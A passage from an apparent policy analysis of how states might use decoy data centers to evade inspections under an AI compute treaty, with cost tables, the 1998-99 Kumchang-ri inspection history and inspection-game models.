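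A shutdown can also be useful without a visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could prove its chips were off by disconnecting its main and backup power. Inspectors could probably check this from outside, using the site's power records, what they know of its generators, and possibly thermal images. They would then know that the building wasn't training a model, though not whether it contained chips. The two sides could keep arguing about access without that building becoming more dangerous. However, any real violation elsewhere would continue, and an honest operator would lose $2.3 million for each day its site stayed off.

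### Protecting trade secrets

Operators of real sites will also worry about what inspectors might learn. Scher and Thiergart point out that code can reveal a model's design and the values it has learned, and that governments may come to regard these as among their most sensitive secrets. If the operator needed a day before the visit to clear or hide sensitive material and a day afterward to restore normal work, the two extra days would waste $4.7 million. The loss from a leak could be far larger.

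Several proposals try to limit what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest sites, and perhaps checking only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring. Cankaya suggests that hosts may require inspection teams to include people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another. This would make spying harder, but could also make the team larger and more expensive.

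Inspectors at a suspected decoy need to find out only whether AI chips are there, which is simpler than finding out what the chips at a declared site are computing. They can identify the hardware without reading any code, and the operator could switch off the sampled servers and cover the screens before the inspection.

A decoy has no trade secrets to protect, but its owner can claim it does. Inspectors can't test the claim without seeing the areas the owner wants to close. A rule that protects honest companies' trade secrets would therefore also give a decoy's owner a free excuse for delay. A treaty could limit this abuse by letting hosts hide code and screens but not whole rooms.

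### How quickly inspectors can expose a decoy

If the racks are empty, inspectors only have to walk through the building. If each pair of inspectors can cover 5,000 square meters an hour, five pairs would finish the most compact version of the reference site, about 15,000 square meters, in under an hour. A building with the 100,000-square-meter footprint of the Ajman site would take them about four hours. An operating decoy with heaters is almost as easy to check, because inspectors can follow the power cables to whatever is drawing the electricity.

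Replica servers take more work to check, but inspectors only have to open a sample, and Baker's formula also gives the sample size needed within a single site. The table is calculated for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one real server if the stated number is present. It again assumes five pairs of inspectors, each taking five minutes per server. The last two rows account for inspectors not opening the same server twice.

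| Real servers among the 9,600 | H100s they would hold | Servers to open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 (half) | 38,400 | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 960 (a tenth) | 7,680 | 44 | 45 minutes |
| 96 (one in a hundred) | 768 | About 450 | 7.5 hours |
| 2 | 16 | 8,640 | 18 eight-hour days |

Inspectors could thus rule out a large secret data center in a morning and a cluster of 768 chips by the end of the day. Only a treaty with a threshold as low as 16 H100s would force them to open nearly every server, turning the visit into a full count costing more than $2 million. How much a decoy with replicas costs the inspecting side therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

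Staff interviews could run at the same time. Baker and colleagues describe interviews as relatively simple and well established, though how well they work depends on how well people can lie. Asking the technicians about routine repairs might be enough to show that they had never worked on an AI server.

An empty hall is less convincing the more notice the site had. If 50 crews could each remove six servers an hour, they could take out 600 in two hours, or about 6 percent of a full site, and 7,200 in 24 hours, or 75 percent. After two hours' notice, an empty hall would be strong evidence that the site had not held a large working cluster that morning. After a full day's notice, inspectors would also want satellite images of the roads to see whether a line of trucks had left.

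Two hours' notice would be hard to arrange for an undeclared building in another country unless inspectors were already nearby. Removing servers also leaves no evidence as clear as the uranium particles in Iran. Inspectors could look for cut cables, worn rack rails and maintenance logs, but they might still disagree about what they found.

### Visits that take longer

On a large campus, the host could move equipment from one building to another ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes posting people at the exits of rooms and buildings to check whatever comes out. With ten buildings and two exits each, this would take 20 people besides the search team. Keeping them there for three days would cost about $740,000, roughly doubling the cost of the visit.

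Underground space is harder to rule out because inspectors may not know it exists. They can compare the building with its plans, trace its power and cooling lines, and ask for past satellite images that show how much earth the builders removed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests how large such a search could be. Its rules would allow up to 40 inspectors to search as much as 1,000 square kilometers for 60 days, though the treaty is not in force and its organization can only practice inspections in field exercises. At the IAEA's daily rate, a search of that size would cost about $30 million. A data center site covers a tiny fraction of that area, so a search for hidden halls should cost much less.

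Inspectors may also want to check that an empty hall stays empty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, checking every truck that left. Keeping 30 people at one site for a year takes almost 11,000 inspector-days, more than three quarters of the days the IAEA spends in the field worldwide each year. Cameras and seals on the doors would be much cheaper, and a later thermal image could show whether anyone had started using the building.

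Limited access can leave a visit inconclusive even if every rack the inspectors see is empty. If the host closed off a tenth of the racks, that area could hold 7,680 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 38 days. Those chips would need about 10 MW, so inspectors could ask to meter the area's power supply. A reading near zero would show that no such run was under way, but a reading of 10 MW wouldn't settle the question, because heaters could draw the same power.

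## The diplomatic price of an inspection

A visit to the reference site would cost the inspecting side between about $430,000 and a few million dollars, provided the host lets the inspectors in. At an undeclared site, the inspecting government may have to bargain for access, perhaps by offering aid or opening sites of its own. It may also lose credibility if the inspectors find nothing.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

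In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspections on Soviet soil. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

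Money can't explain the disagreement. At the IAEA's present daily rate, four more visits a year by ten inspectors for three days each would cost about $1.5 million. The visits also gave each side a chance to spy on the other. (The two governments disagreed about procedures and treaty language as well, so the number of visits may not have been decisive.)

Daley expects the same difficulty with AI. An inspector checking whether a data center has stayed within a limit could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A host therefore gives up valuable information when it lets inspectors into a real data center. The owner of a decoy can demand the same concessions for access while revealing almost nothing, as long as the other side doesn't know that the building is a decoy.

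### The suspicion about Kumchang-ri

The United States faced such a demand in 1998 over Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri), an underground site in northwestern North Korea. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium program at Yongbyon in return for two modern reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil. A secret reactor would have broken that agreement.

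The signs of a reactor were much like those of a secret data center: large construction works, a power supply and cooling. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), satellite photographs showed pipelines and tunnels under construction in 1989. Suspicion deepened when it emerged that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline could have been its cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* adds South Korean reports of high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard and a cavern of 400,000 cubic meters. An opposition lawmaker in Seoul claimed that North Korea would soon be able to make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

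American intelligence agencies disagreed about what these signs meant. The journalist Mike Chinoy recounts in a CNN article (2013) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was sure the site was nuclear. Sandy Berger, then the national security adviser, remembered its analysts saying the hole was "perfectly suited for a nuclear reactor." The CIA was more skeptical, and a senior official who examined the evidence could see innocent explanations for nearly all of it.

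Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, offered one such explanation. He was a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department and had made 13 trips to the country. He found that underground building was normal there because the country's leaders remembered the American bombing during the Korean War. He had also flown over the area where he thought the site was and noticed nothing unusual. The flight is weak evidence because he relied on a newspaper report that placed the site northeast of Yongbyon, and later accounts place it to the northwest.

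The argument became public on August 17, 1998, when the *New York Times* published the intelligence findings. Two weeks later North Korea fired a missile over Japan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million for it, but the president could spend the money only if he certified that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the 1994 deal. The administration now needed to see the tunnels to save the deal, so North Korea was in a good position to charge for access.

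### The negotiations

North Korea first said that the site was for storing food and that a visit would cost $300 million. By mid-December 1998 it had dropped the demand for cash, according to American officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*, but it reportedly expected more food aid and an easing of sanctions. North Korea asked for a million tons of grain when the last round of talks opened in February 1999, according to Higgins's chronology in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*.

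The two governments reached an agreement on March 16. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reprints the joint statement, in which North Korea invited an American delegation for a first visit in May and allowed further visits to remove concerns about the site's future use. The United States had "decided to take a step to improve political and economic relations." Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the step was a pilot farming project, and that the American team would have access to the entire site on every visit.

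Nine months passed between the newspaper story and the first visit. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s could complete about nine training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time.

### What the visitors found

A team of 14 Americans spent May 20 to 22, 1999, at Kumchang-ri. According to the State Department's account, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed the underground areas and crossed them several times by a route they chose. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock. The team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there or tried to conceal any part of the complex. Above ground, it saw unfinished dams and an electrical substation.

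The department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework. The site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, although substantial modifications could make it usable for either. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reported that a second team returned in May 2000 and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished.

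CBS News quoted a critic, Henry Sokolski, who objected before the first visit that North Korea had had almost a year to clean out the site. But the site was bare rock, and a spokesman said construction had not yet reached the stage at which inspectors would expect to see reactor equipment, so there was probably nothing to remove. Inspectors in an empty data hall couldn't be as confident that nothing had been removed.

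None of these accounts gives evidence that North Korea built Kumchang-ri as a decoy. The timing also counts against the idea, since the digging was visible in 1989, five years before there was an Agreed Framework to exploit. In 2013 Chinoy wrote that the purpose of the site was still unknown. But the dispute had much the same effect as a decoy. It occupied American negotiators for months and embarrassed the officials who had believed the DIA. In the end, inspectors found an empty cave and North Korea received a shipment of food.

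### How much food, and for what

Estimates of the food range from 100,000 to 600,000 tons, partly because they count different shipments.

| Amount | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tons | American pledges in 1998, through the UN World Food Program | Arms Control Association |
| 100,000 tons | Further aid announced on March 22, 1999, for a World Food Program appeal | Arms Control Association |
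| 100,000 tons | A bilateral project, agreed on April 17, 1999, that American charities ran | GAO |
| At least 500,000 tons | New aid allegedly promised in return for several inspections | Congressional Research Service, as GAO cites it |
| 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million | All the food North Korea received after the inspection | NTI |

The bilateral project is the best documented. *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), from GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes 100,000 tons of emergency food for laborers on public works, plus 1,000 tons of seed potatoes that the charities paid for. Chinoy's article, which says 100,000 tons of potatoes were given in exchange for the visit, seems to conflate the emergency food with the seed potatoes.

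NTI's total could be the bilateral project plus either of the 500,000-ton figures. If it includes the 1998 pledges, NTI is wrong to say that all the food came after the inspection, because CBS News reported in March 1999 that only part of that aid remained to be delivered. If it includes the alleged new promise, the timing fits, but it is uncertain whether that promise was made. The Arms Control Association traces a similar claim to press reports of a confidential document attached to the March agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999) gives some support to the reading that includes the 1998 pledges. It reports that Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House committee on foreign relations, complained the day after the deal that the administration had already provided "almost 600,000 tons" to gain access.

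In both readings, the aid announced in March and the bilateral project are the same 100,000 tons. They probably were the same, since the Arms Control Association expected the charities to use food from the World Food Program. If they were separate, the total would be 700,000 tons.

NTI's valuation works out to $500 a ton, so the bilateral food alone would have been worth about $50 million. The $300 million total is harder to trust, because it equals the fee North Korea first demanded and NTI cites South Korean magazine articles for it. It would also be three quarters of the nearly $400 million that GAO says the United States had spent on food for North Korea since 1995.

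The United States never accepted that the food was a payment. Albright said that it had rejected North Korea's demands for "compensation." Officials told GAO that the aid was humanitarian but that North Korea saw it partly as something it received for allowing the inspection. On December 12, 1998, the day after a round of talks ended, a State Department spokesman denied any link between food and politics, but other officials, speaking on background, clearly connected the food with access. Albright announced the farming project and the inspection in the same statement, so it is hard to believe that the two were unrelated. But North Korea was suffering a famine, and the United States had been sending food for years, so some of the aid would surely have gone there anyway.

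The denial had a practical purpose, because if Washington had admitted to paying, the next host could have asked for more. Gilman feared that North Korea and other hostile states would start to charge the United States for proving that they were keeping their agreements. Under an AI treaty, the same precedent would give even states with no violation to hide a reason to build decoys, because they could sell access to them.

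### Credibility, sources and allies

The empty tunnels hurt the DIA most. A former senior official told Chinoy that the agency had "hyped their findings unbelievably" and dropped its caveats as the reports reached more senior people. Gary Samore, who had urged the White House to treat the site as a serious problem, called that advice the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant. Many officials became wary of later intelligence about North Korea. Chinoy brought up the episode in 2013, when the DIA made another disputed claim about North Korea, and The World (2016) quoted him in an article about why experts and reporters in Seoul tend to distrust Pentagon claims about the North.

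The damage to American credibility abroad is harder to see in this case than in Iraq, where the United States and its allies went to war in 2003 over weapons that nobody found. In October 2002, Washington had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Crying Wolf on Iraqi WMD Costs US Credibility on North Korea*, reports that after the search in Iraq failed, China questioned this accusation publicly, South Korean officials did so quietly, and similar doubts arose in Japan. Wolfsthal allows that these governments may have had other reasons to disagree, and that Iraq gave them an excuse. A mistaken war is also far more damaging than a mistaken inspection, so Iraq is an upper bound on the diplomatic damage.

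An accuser can answer such doubts by showing its evidence, but that may reveal how it collected the evidence. Washington had apparently refused to share its evidence on uranium even with South Korea, which added to the suspicion. Wolfsthal thought Washington should share more, though North Korea might learn something about American methods. A decoy makes this problem worse because its owner knows exactly which signals the site gives off and can work out from an accusation which ones the accuser detected. The accuser could limit the damage by relying on commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy.

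Disputes over secret sources can also divide allies who agree on the threat. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea was enriching uranium at Kusong, in the same part of the country as Kumchang-ri. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Washington protested at once because it believed he was using American intelligence. According to an earlier article in The Korea Times (2026), Chung had cited comments by the head of the IAEA. An unnamed expert in that article worried about lasting harm to trust between the two countries.

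The allies handled Kumchang-ri better. William Perry, the former defense secretary who was reviewing American policy, traveled to Seoul and Tokyo before he went to Pyongyang. Paik (1999) writes in *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* that Perry took a joint message from all three governments, so that North Korea could not play them off against one another.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

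The United States had to bargain over Kumchang-ri partly because it had no right to a short-notice visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right through challenge inspections, which the host may not refuse. Yet no state appears to have requested one since the convention came into force in 1997.

Part of the explanation may be that the threat of an inspection has kept states from cheating, or that routine inspections leave little to suspect. But there must be other reasons, because governments have accused one another of serious violations. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and asked the convention's inspectors to confirm what the poison was, but did not ask them to search a site in Russia.

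Britain's choice suggests another explanation, that states have less diplomatically risky options. They can ask for clarification in private, publish their own intelligence, impose sanctions or invite inspectors into their own country to examine evidence. None of these requires the accuser to name a building where the evidence is supposed to be.

The third explanation is that requesting an inspection carries too much diplomatic risk. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can say they cleared it. The convention's executive council can also block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, and can consider making an abusive accuser pay for the inspection. The accused state may respond by requesting an inspection of a site the accuser would rather keep closed. The first request will also seem more dramatic the longer the right goes unused.

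The absence of requests doesn't show which explanation is right. Kumchang-ri suggests that what a government must give up to get an inspection matters, but also that it will make the concession when enough is at stake. The lack of requests is discouraging for a decoy's owner. If states are this reluctant to demand inspections, a decoy might attract satellite imaging and requests for records for years but never a visit, and those checks are cheap.

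### Routine visits and empty results

Much of the diplomatic difficulty of an inspection comes from the accusation, and a treaty can arrange visits that don't involve one. New START inspectors could visit without claiming that anyone had cheated. Kumchang-ri is a small example too. The first visit took months of talks, but the March agreement already provided for the second. The State Department reported that North Korea gave the team unhampered access and that the work went quickly. It mentioned no new concession in its announcement, although the charities were still handing out food from the 1999 project that month.

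*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes similar routine checks for data centers, with access to the newest chips depending on compliance. A state that wanted those chips would then lose access to them by keeping inspectors out, instead of winning concessions for letting them in. This condition would have less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

Routine visits go to declared sites, however, and a decoy is undeclared. To cover decoys, a treaty would need to set aside some visits that each side could use at any building without giving a reason. The governments would still have to bargain over the number of visits, as in 1963, but they would do so once, before anyone had a particular building in mind. Neither side would need to reveal intelligence to justify a visit.

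An inspection that finds nothing can also be useful. Officials and critics in Washington both expected the team at Kumchang-ri to find nothing, because North Korea probably wouldn't have agreed to the visit otherwise. Paik argues that a completely clean site was the best outcome for the Clinton administration, which wanted to show Congress that North Korea had kept the agreement. Perry arrived in Pyongyang the day after the inspectors left. If the inspection helped keep Yongbyon frozen, it may have been worthwhile even though the tunnels were empty.

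But the reassurance covered only one site. Before the visit, a Republican aide had pointed out that North Korea had thousands of other caves, and a month afterward the State Department was still suspicious about what the inspected tunnels were for. Sokolski had noted in March 1999 that the country was reportedly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2002 American intelligence concluded that it had a secret enrichment program. An inspector who finds a decoy data center empty would likewise learn little about the rest of the country.

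The effect of an empty result on the accuser's reputation depends on what the inspectors see. Bare tunnels or an idle data hall can have an innocent explanation, so the accuser looks careless. A hall full of heaters and replica servers is much harder to explain, and would mostly embarrass the host. Cheaper decoys, especially existing empty buildings, may therefore do the accuser more political damage than elaborate ones.

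### Which costs have a dollar price

The negotiators' time would cost about $370,000 if ten officials spent two weeks on each of four rounds of talks, at the IAEA's staff cost of $920 per person per day.

Concessions also cost money, but only aid that would not have been given anyway should count. For Kumchang-ri, the cost could range from almost nothing, if North Korea would have received all the food regardless, to $300 million, if NTI's figures are right and it would have received none. If only the bilateral project was a concession, the cost was about $50 million. By comparison, 14 inspectors for seven days would cost $1.2 million at the IAEA's present rate. Even the $50 million overstates the loss, since the United States had humanitarian reasons to want the food delivered. GAO reports that the food reached nearly 2.7 million people, though the potato crop failed, yielding about 3,000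 tons, mostly in poor condition.

Only part of the cost of retaliation in kind can be estimated. If the accused state demanded a visit to a working data center the size of the reference site, a three-day stoppage would waste about $7 million, or about $12 million if it lasted two more days to protect secrets. A site ten times as large would lose ten times as much. Neither figure includes whatever the visitors learned. The exchange would also be unequal, because the accuser would have stopped a working data center while the other side had stopped only a decoy.

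| Cost to the accuser | Estimate in dollars | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators' time | $370,000 | Other business that the officials put off |
| Concessions for access | $0 to $300 million, or $50 million for the bilateral food alone | Higher demands from the next host |
| A return visit to a 100 MW site | $7 million to $12 million | Secrets the visitors learn |
| Exposed intelligence sources | None | Everything |
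| Lost credibility | None | Everything |
| Friction with allies | None | Everything |

The harm from a false accusation, the loss of an intelligence source and the possible collapse of the treaty have no market price. No one can run the same dispute twice to see what a false accusation changed. A government could estimate the cost of replacing a technical source, such as a sensor, but not the value of the warnings it would miss in the meantime. The collapse of the treaty is even harder to price. Work under the Agreed Framework stopped while the United States and North Korea argued about Kumchang-ri. If North Korea had kept the inspectors out, the United States might have abandoned a freeze on a real plutonium program because of empty tunnels.

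## Comparing the two costs in worked cases

A new decoy with real outdoor equipment costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while an inspection visit that the host doesn't obstruct costs well under one million. Based on those two figures alone, nobody should build a decoy. The comparison changes if the building already exists, if the inspecting side has to pay for access, or if a treaty allows only a few visits a year.

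### Cost ratios for six decoys

The table divides the price of each of six decoys by the cost of each of three ways to establish what it is. Each cell gives a middle estimate and a range. The range runs from the lowest decoy price divided by the highest inspection cost to the highest price divided by the lowest cost.

The remote checks are a new image, two thermal images and a request for records. The low estimate covers only the new image, and the high estimate adds a year-long formal request for explanation. A routine visit is short and involves no dispute over access. A contested visit adds the negotiators' time and a concession worth $50 million, the value of the bilateral food aid in the Kumchang-ri case. The low estimate for a contested visit leaves out the concession, and the high estimate includes $300 million of food and a return visit to a working data center.

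For new buildings, the middle estimate uses American prices and the low estimate uses Chinese prices. The high estimate for idle buildings assumes that a tenant wanted the space. The $5 million for using an idle hall as a visual decoy is an assumption, and the marginal cost could be close to zero.

| Decoy and first-year price | Remote checks, $36,000 ($5,000 to $128,000) | Routine visit, $570,000 ($430,000 to $710,000) | Contested visit, $51 million ($0.8 million to $313 million) |
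|---|---|---|---|
| New visual, $443 million ($71 million to $1,063 million) | 12,000 (550 to 210,000) | 780 (100 to 2,500) | 8.7 (0.2 to 1,300) |
| New operating, $912 million ($662 million to $1,222 million) | 25,000 (5,200 to 240,000) | 1,600 (930 to 2,800) | 18 (2.1 to 1,500) |
| New documented, $946 million ($665 million to $1,378 million) | 26,000 (5,200 to 280,000) | 1,700 (940 to 3,200) | 19 (2.1 to 1,700) |
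| Idle building, visual, $5 million ($0 to $92 million) | 140 (0 to 18,000) | 8.8 (0 to 210) | 0.1 (0 to 120) |
| Idle building, operating, $59 million ($15 million to $200 million) | 1,600 (120 to 40,000) | 100 (21 to 470) | 1.2 (0.05 to 250) |
| Idle building, documented, $93 million ($18 million to $356 million) | 2,600 (140 to 71,000) | 160 (25 to 830) | 1.8 (0.06 to 450) |

Every middle ratio for a routine visit is well above 1. A decoy would have to cost less than $570,000 to be cheaper than the visit, which is possible only with a hall that nobody wants. The remote-check column is too favorable to the inspecting side, because operating and documented decoys can pass some or all of these checks. The visit columns are the right comparison for those decoys.

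The figures in the contested column depend almost entirely on the value of the concession. A new documented decoy would break even only if the other side gave up about $945 million for access, three times the highest estimate of what the Kumchang-ri food was worth. An operating decoy in an idle building would break even with a concession of about $58 million.

A concession also differs from the other costs, such as inspectors' salaries and plane tickets, because the deceiver receives it. Receiving $50 million of food would reduce the deceiver's net cost for an operating decoy in an idle building to $9 million. With a $5 million visual decoy, the deceiver would make a profit of $45 million. A government that refuses to pay for access removes that profit and most of its own cost.

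### One real site and five visits

The ratios treat each decoy separately and assume that inspectors can visit any site if they are willing to pay. Suppose instead that a violator has one real hidden site the size of the reference site, surrounded by N decoys that look equally suspicious, and that the treaty allows K visits a year. Then:

chance of finding the real site = K ÷ (N + 1), for K no larger than N + 1

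The table assumes five visits and three prices per decoy. The highest price, $1.2 billion, is the estimate from Epoch AI's model for constructing a complete 100 MW building. The other two are illustrative. $100 million is close to the price of a documented decoy in an idle building, and $5 million represents an idle hall.

| Decoys | Chance of finding the real site | Total at $1.2 billion each | Total at $100 million each | Total at $5 million each |
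|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | $4.8 billion | $400 million | $20 million |
| 9 | 50% | $10.8 billion | $900 million | $45 million |
| 24 | 20% | $28.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $120 million |
| 49 | 10% | $58.8 billion | $4.9 billion | $245 million |

The first four decoys don't protect the real site, because five visits are enough for inspectors to check all five sites. Reducing the chance that inspectors visit the real site to 20 percent takes 24 decoys. At $1.2 billion each, the 24 decoys would together cost more than seven times as much as the $3.8 billion real site. At $100 million each, they would cost 63 percent as much, and at $5 million each only 3 percent.

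The decoys protect the real site mainly because visits are limited. Without a limit, inspectors could visit all 25 sites for about $14 million and be certain of finding the real one. Each extra visit would cost $570,000, and the violator would need five more decoys to keep the chance of discovery at 20 percent, which would cost $25 million at the lowest price. With New START's 18 visits, the violator would need 89 decoys.

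### Screening before a visit

Remote checks reduce the number of sites that compete for visits. If they expose 80 percent of the decoys, the violator has to build 120 to have 24 left. The total becomes $144 billion at the highest price, $12 billion at the middle one and $600 million at the lowest. (If the checks catch each decoy independently, the number left will vary, and the chance of finding the real site will be slightly higher, about 20.7 percent.)

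Checking all 121 sites at $36,000 each would cost $4.4 million. It would force the violator to build 96 extra decoys, which would cost $480 million even at $5 million each. Only more visits would give the inspecting side at least as much value for its money.

Cheaper decoys are easier to screen out, however. A $5 million decoy is likely to be an idle hall. A real site is hot during a training run, so inspectors could use thermal images to move cold buildings to the end of their list. Electricity for the reference site costs $4.9 million a month, so $5 million would keep the hall warm for about one month of the year. If the checks exposed 95 percent of such halls, the builder would spend $100 million for each one that survived, which is the cost of a single decoy that no remote check could expose.

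Leaks by insiders have the same effect as screening. If, as assumed earlier, 100 people know about each decoy and each person has a 1 percent chance of talking within a year, leaks would expose 63 percent of the decoys, and the violator would need 65 decoys instead of 24.

Screening can also mistakenly clear the real site. If this happens one time in ten, the chance of finding the site falls from 20 to 18 percent. The violator can try to cause this error by making the real site look like a decoy, which may be cheaper than making more decoys look real.

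### When decoys are worth their price

Whether 24 decoys are worth $2.4 billion depends on what discovery would cost the violator. Call that amount W. With no decoys, the first of the five visits would find the real site. Nine decoys would cut the chance to 50 percent, so they would save the violator half of W on average. They are therefore worth buying only if W is more than 18 times the price of one decoy, and no other number of decoys lowers that requirement. In general, with K visits:

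decoys can pay only if W is greater than (4K − 2) × price of one decoy

If W is $3.8 billion, the full price of the real site, each decoy has to cost less than the amounts below.

| Visits a year | W as a multiple of the decoy price | Highest worthwhile price, no screening | Highest worthwhile price, 80% screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.9 billion | $380 million |
| 5 | 18 | $211 million | $42 million |
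| 18 | 70 | $54 million | $11 million |

With five visits and no screening, most idle buildings qualify, but the only new decoy that might is a bare shell with empty casings. If screening removes 80 percent, an idle building with a full year's electricity is too expensive. With both screening and 18 visits, only buildings that cost almost nothing to use still qualify.

W could be much lower or higher than $3.8 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a regime to dismantle hidden capacity or bring it under monitoring, and in the second case the violator would keep its chips, which would lower W. Punishment could raise W well above the price of the equipment. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator unless the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered world opinion, the injured country's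 political response, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go further. If none of these is likely, a violator loses little by being discovered and has little reason to pay for decoys.

Delay can be worth something even if inspectors eventually find the site. With five evenly spaced visits a year, inspectors who cross off each site after visiting it would need 13 visits on average to find one real site among 25. Without decoys they would need one. The 12 extra visits take about 29 months. Dividing the cost of the decoys by that time gives a price of about $4 million per month gained at $5 million a decoy, $83 million at $100 million, and $1 billion at $1.2 billion. (Decoys that use electricity would cost more, since the bill comes every year.)

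By comparison, owning and running the real site costs $71 million a month. A violator who valued an extra month at about that much would readily buy the cheapest decoys, hesitate over the mid-priced ones and reject new buildings.

How much those months matter depends on the training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes the real site less than four days, so it could probably finish before any inspector arrived, with or without decoys. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes a little over a year. Inspectors would almost certainly interrupt it if there were no decoys, but with 24 decoys it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of finishing. Decoys are therefore most useful for protecting very long runs, or a long series of shorter ones.

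The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 24 decoys at $100 million each, five visits, no screening and a target of 20 percent.

| Assumption | Range | Cost of the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a decoy | $5 million to $1.2 billion | $120 million to $28.8 billion |
| Share exposed by screening | None to 95% | $2.4 billion to $48 billion |
| Visits a year | 5 to 18 | $2.4 billion to $8.9 billion |
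| Acceptable chance of discovery | 50% to 10% | $0.9 billion to $4.9 billion |

The price of a decoy affects the total most, by a factor of 240, and depends mainly on whether the state has idle buildings. The value of delay isn't in the table because it affects what the violator is willing to pay, not what the decoys cost. It is also the hardest quantity to put a limit on. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from one long run might value an undisturbed year at tens of billions of dollars, and would then be willing to pay even for new buildings.

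### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied limited inspections since the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. It allows for the other side tampering with the population the inspector samples from. Building decoys is tampering of this kind, since it adds harmless sites to that population and leaves the violation in place.

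Under a test ban, natural tremors serve as decoys. If a country had 49 unexplained natural tremors and one real test in a year, the three visits that Khrushchev offered in 1963 would have had a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and the seven that Washington wanted would have had a 14 percent chance.

Simple game theory also explains why inspectors should choose partly at random. If they always went to the most suspicious sites, the violator could make the decoys look slightly more suspicious than the real site, and the inspectors would use up their visits on decoys. If they chose entirely at random, their chance of finding the real site would be K ÷ (N + 1) however the violator arranged the decoys. The violator can keep their chance from rising above that figure by making all the sites look alike. Real inspectors would want to use their evidence too, but they should keep some visits for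 sites that are only moderately suspicious.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and stresses that inspectors have to use limited resources strategically. Part of the strategy is deciding when to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods while the other side counts them.

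Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and a violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the violator can cheat safely in the other. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector comes in the first month with a probability of one third and otherwise waits until the second. The violator's average gain is then one third whichever month it chooses. With five inspections in 12 months, the same formula gives a 35 percent chance of an inspection in the first month. This is lower than the 42 percent from spreading them evenly, because an unused inspection continues to deter.

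A decoy can therefore help a violator by using up the visits early. Once no visits are left, the violator in von Stengel's model can cheat in every remaining period. If the last visit of the year took place at the end of October, the real site could complete about 16 runs of 10²⁵ operations before the yearly count of visits reset.

Von Stengel also analyzes "inspector leadership," in which the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule. The would-be violator then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A treaty body could do something similar by publishing its selection rule, but not the dates or sites, and always keeping a visit in reserve.

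This result doesn't carry over fully, because the model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress. With decoys, inspectors can arrive in the right month at the wrong building. Suppose getting caught costs b times as much as success is worth, and inspectors make one visit that month to a randomly chosen site. The violator's average gain, as a multiple of the value of success, is:

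(N − b) ÷ (N + 1)

This is positive whenever there are more decoys than b. A penalty ten times the value of the violation would stop deterring the violator once it had 11 equally suspicious decoys, even if it knew a visit was coming. Von Stengel mentions work by Rinderle on inspections that can miss violations or raise false alarms, which is closer to the decoy problem than Dresher's original model.

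### The MX missile shelters

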